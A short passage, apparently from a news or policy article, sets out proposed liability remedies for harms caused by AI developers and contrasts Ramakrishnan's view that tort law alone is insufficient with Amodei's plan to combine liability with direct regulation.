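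He suggests several remedies that legislatures could adopt. A company that harmed someone would pay extra damages if it had not looked for the problem or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for that failure. Penalties could also apply if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer was using. The most careful company's practice would then be evidence against the others, which would give every developer a reason to copy it, though some might respond by adopting fewer precautions that others could be blamed for lacking.

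Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this is enough. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that direct regulation might be premature. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging, and he wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks before anyone is hurt and to give independent parties the power to check. Amodei would use both liability and direct regulation. Under his proposal, InfoCom reports, a company that met every new safety requirement would still be liable for the harm it caused, so it would still have reason to look for problems after a regulator's approval.
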